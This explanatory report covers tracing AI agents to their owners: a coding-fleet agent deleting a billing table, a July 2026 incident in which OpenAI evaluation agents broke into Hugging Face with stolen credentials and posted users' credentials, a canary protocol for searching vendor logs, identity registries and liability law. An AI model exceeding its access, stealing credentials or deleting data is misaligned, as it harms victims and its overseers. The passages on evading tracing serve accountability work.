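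An outcome can have both shared and individual causes. In the coding fleet, the deletion required the false note, the unchecked script, `fleet-svc`'s permission to delete tables, and the rule that instances run pending scripts without review. Correcting the note would have prevented this deletion. Removing the permission would also prevent deletions by instances that believe other false notes, so the permission is the better cause to act on, even though no agent chose it.

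It is less certain whether automated diagnoses lead to good repairs. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps they identify makes failed runs succeed. Deng and colleagues have indirect evidence that diagnoses help. When they added their diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written advice for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

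## Tracing an agent to the person or organisation behind it

The operator of the coding fleet can investigate the deleted table because it runs both the agents and the database. When the agent comes from outside, the victim has a log of its actions, but the model's *vendor*, the company that hosts the model and charges for its use, has the record of the account behind it. Neither the victim nor the vendor can link the actions to the account on its own.

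### From July 16 to July 20

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an attack carried out by AI agents. The company used AI agents of its own to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and within hours they had reconstructed the timeline and separated real damage from decoys. But when it published the disclosure, Hugging Face did not know which model the attacking agents used. It could have been a vendor's model with its safeguards bypassed, or an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

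OpenAI did not recognise its own agents either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. At first, nothing linked the July 19 alert about its package service to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, three clues joined the investigations the next day:

- OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account that the agents had used on another company's storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.
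- Hugging Face had come across the same storage account in its own investigation.
- Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service.

This depended on luck, because the agents left stolen credentials where OpenAI was looking. The case was also easier because OpenAI had developed the models, hosted them and started the agents itself, so it did not have to search for a customer.

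Other victims learned of the agents' actions from OpenAI. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Some of the owners might otherwise never have found out.

### Searching the vendor's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a deliberate way to connect the two sets of records. It relies on a *canary*, a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. When the agent passes the text to its model, the canary enters the vendor's log next to the customer's account. The protocol has four steps:

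1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, receives a report and works out what the agent reads. It secretly chooses one or more canaries and places them there.
2. The authority records the time $\tau$ at which the agent read the content. It sends the canaries to each participating vendor with a search window from $\tau-\delta$ to $\tau+\delta$, where $\delta$ allows for delays and inaccurate clocks.
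3. Each vendor checks the inputs of every session that was active in the window and ranks the sessions that contain enough of the canaries.
4. The vendor warns, slows or suspends the matching account, or passes the result to the authority for further investigation or legal proceedings.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as an invented reference code in a customer support message. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can send it the canary. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the canary there, with a trigger that records when something reads it. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it does not implicate anyone else.

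Ordinary software can lose an exact string before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may mishear a reference code, for example, and a summary may omit it. The protocol therefore has a second kind of canary, a property of the content such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Many sessions share any one property, so the authority secretly picks a combination. If $K$ is the set of chosen properties and $F$ is the set that the vendor detects in a session, the session matches when

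$$|F \cap K| \ge m$$

where $m$ is the number of properties that the vendor requires.

### Detection and false matches

*Who Owns This Agent?* tests the protocol in three settings. The first uses about 200,000 conversations that a small language model wrote. The second uses real web pages, 10,000 with canaries and about 200,000 without. In the third, an agent tries to solve 15 web hacking challenges.

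Exact strings worked almost perfectly when nothing filtered the agent's input. The vendor's search recovered every code in the conversations and every random identifier in the hacking challenges. When a language model first extracted the useful text from web pages, the most durable strings still got through more than 60% of the time.

Combinations of properties produced more mistakes:

| Setting | Properties required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
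| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Hacking challenges | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

These false-match rates are high for a large vendor. If 10,000 conversations are active in the window and only one contains the canaries, requiring three of five properties would wrongly match about 150 conversations. Requiring six of nine would reduce this to about 20, but would have a one in five chance of missing the right conversation. Either list could help an investigator, but neither would justify suspending every account on it.

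The authority could repeat the search with a new combination. If false matches in the two rounds were independent, only about two of the 10,000 conversations would wrongly match three of five properties both times, and the right one would have a 93% chance of matching both times. The true number of false matches would probably be higher, because some sessions have many of the properties. In the hacking tests, an average unmarked session appeared to have 6.3 of the 28 possible properties. If these occurred independently and equally often, about 0.8% of unmarked sessions would match five of seven chosen properties, but the measured rate was 3.8%.

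The detection rates may also be lower in practice. In the web and hacking tests, marked examples were longer than unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text. The hacking tests had only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single false match in one search changes the false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. None of the tests used a vendor's real logs.

The work a search takes depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the vendor's whole archive. In tests with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, the time to search for exact strings rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the vendor's stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching the text character by character. At the same rate, a million sessions would take about 77 times as much work as the largest test, though the vendor could divide the work among many machines. Searching for properties takes more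 work because the vendor has to run a classifier on every session.

An owner who wants to avoid being traced can interfere with what the agent reads. This weakened the search considerably in some tests, but it also tended to remove information the agent needed for its task.

### Where the search fails

The protocol works without the owner's cooperation but requires the vendor's. The vendor must keep its customers' inputs long enough to search them and must report the results honestly. The authority must also be able to give the agent an input and know when the agent read it, which may not be possible if the agent acts once and disappears.

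The largest gap is agents whose owners run the model on their own machines, because no vendor has a log of what they do. Hugging Face showed that this is practical during its own investigation. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, and none of the attack data left its systems. An attacker could keep its data private in the same way. A search of vendor logs still covers open-weight models that a company hosts for customers.

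The account with the vendor may also belong to an intermediary. If a company sells a coding tool built on a vendor's model, thousands of its customers' agents might use one account. The vendor can identify the company, which then has to search its own records for the customer.

It is uncertain whether the protocol would have worked in July. Hugging Face could have put a canary in a dataset the agents were reading and asked the main vendors to search for it. But the agents were running in an internal OpenAI evaluation, so a search limited to customers' sessions would have missed them.

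### When many agents read the same content

*Who Owns This Agent?* does not test this case. Under its rules, the vendor would return every matching session.

A search that returns many sessions can still identify the agents' owner if all the sessions belong to one account. Suppose all 200 coding agents in a fleet read a marked page on another company's website, and one of them then floods the site with requests. The search might return 200 sessions, all from the same account. The website's owner would know whom to contact, but the fleet's operator would still have to find the responsible instance in its own logs.

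When the sessions belong to several accounts, a match shows whose agents read the page but not whose agent caused the harm. If agents from 300 accounts read it, all 300 accounts are suspects. The website can avoid this by showing each visitor a different string, then searching only for the one it showed to the visitor who sent the harmful requests. To do this, it needs a way to link the reading and the harm to the same visitor, such as a login or a network connection.

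Properties are less suitable for this. When the vendor required five of nine properties, a conversation marked with one combination matched a different combination 1.9% of the time. A search for one of 300 differently marked conversations would therefore return about six wrong ones.

Agents also pass on what they read. In July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' message board. A canary in the same text could have spread to agents that never visited Hugging Face. The search would still have led to the same owner, but this kind of spread could mislead an investigator when agents from different companies share information. The search could also have matched the account of the victim, Hugging Face, if it had used a vendor's model to analyse a log that contained the canary.

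### Pseudonymous identity in China

The other proposals connect an agent to its owner before it acts, so they can cover agents on privately run models as long as the owners take part.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026. An owner proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, then links each agent's public key to a pseudonym. When a service requires proof, the agent signs its request, and the service can verify that the agent has a registered owner without learning the owner's name. The ministry knows who the owner is, and a second government body, the State Information Center, knows which agents belong to the pseudonym. Neither agency has both pieces of information, so a legal authority has to obtain information from both to identify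 an agent's owner.

The best argument for this design is that online services rarely need to know an owner's name, but someone who has been harmed needs a specific person to hold responsible. He and colleagues argue that monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are useful but cannot by themselves give the harmed party such a person. They also point out that owners have good reasons not to identify themselves to every platform their agents use.

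The main objection is that both agencies belong to the same state. He and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic, and that a state able to compel both agencies can identify any owner. They reply that compelling both at least leaves a record in two places. This arrangement is useful against an official who misuses one agency's data, but it is weak protection for someone the government itself wants to find. Two of the four authors work for organisations that help run the system, and the paper contains no measurements of how the system works in practice.

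Owners also lose some privacy towards services, because a service can link all of an agent's signed requests to one another, even without the owner's name. The system can also be too coarse to attribute actions to individual agents, because sub-agents that connect to their tools through their parent's server inherit its link to the owner. The registered owner could also be someone who lent their name to the person in charge.

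### Public registries

Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry that anyone dealing with an agent could check. It would list registered entities, their owners and their public keys. An agent would sign its request, and the other party would check the signature against the registry. Arbel and colleagues expect this check to take 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. An entry could also set limits, such as a $10,000 maximum on the value of contracts.

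A registry would let a business check an agent's identity and authority before anything goes wrong, without help from a model vendor. But harmful agents are the least likely to be registered. Arbel and colleagues agree that voluntary registration would be insufficient, since accident victims don't choose which agents they encounter and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require registration for agents that take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check it. This could keep unregistered agents away from banks and online shops, but it would do little against an agent that breaks in through a software flaw, because that agent doesn't present credentials to anyone.

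The effect on privacy depends on who can see the owners' names. A fully public list would let competitors or stalkers look up which agents a person owns. Arbel and colleagues want ownership to be transparent, but they also compare an agent's credential to a payment card. The merchant sees that the card is valid, and the bank reveals the holder only under legal process. A registry that worked this way would have to keep owners' names out of its public part. It would then resemble the Chinese scheme, but with one organisation able to identify the owner instead of two.

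### The A-corp

In Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the registry would list *A-corps*, AI-run companies designed to provide both thin and thick identity. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its human owner would give the main digital key to a managing agent, which could issue restricted keys to other agents. A restricted key might let an agent read network settings, for instance, or spend up to $100. The law would treat every action taken with any of these keys as the company's own.

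This would make it much easier to claim compensation. A victim could claim against the company, which would still exist and have assets, without working out which of 17 copies acted or whether that copy still exists. The signatures would also show which key authorised the action and who issued that key.

However, the company might have few assets. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an owner would normally lose no more than they had invested. They point out that courts can already hold owners personally liable in cases of underfunding or fraud, and that lawmakers could remove the limit if it caused problems.

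A more serious objection is that agents can act without signing. Under the proposal, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, and an agent in an A-corp could do the same without presenting its own key. The victim would then need another way to find the owner, such as searching vendors' logs.

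### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires records for some systems, and California's AB 316 limits how companies can defend themselves in court. Neither law requires every agent to carry an identity that can be traced to its owner.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include many systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but each entry describes a system, not each running copy. The 200 coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties would not apply to them.

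Article 50 covers a wider range of systems. It requires that people who interact directly with an AI system be able to know that it is an AI, unless this is obvious, but doesn't give them a right to know who owns it. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it might not have required logs from an internal evaluation like the one in July. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for many systems.

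The Act partly addresses systems that several companies build together. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with most of its component suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. This requirement doesn't apply when two companies' agents interact online, because neither company supplies the other.

Since January 1, 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

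Suppose one of the coding agents had asked another company's agent to prepare a test database, and the second agent had deleted the billing table. A customer could sue the fleet's operator, the other company and the developers of both models. None of them could avoid liability by arguing that an agent acted autonomously, but each could try to show that another was more at fault. Their logs would be important evidence, though AB 316 does not require them to keep any. The customer would still have to find out whom to sue.

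The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. But the directive compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover a company's lost billing records.

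Identifying the owner in July did not settle who was legally responsible. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, victims in the UK and EU have the same duty to report a data breach whether or not the attacker is human, but the law is less clear on computer misuse offences and on who answers for an agent's acts. Fifteen US state attorneys general told OpenAI on August 4 to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

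An AI safety group then sued OpenAI over the attack, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and wants a court order to stop them from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI had acknowledged in July that the agents were its own.
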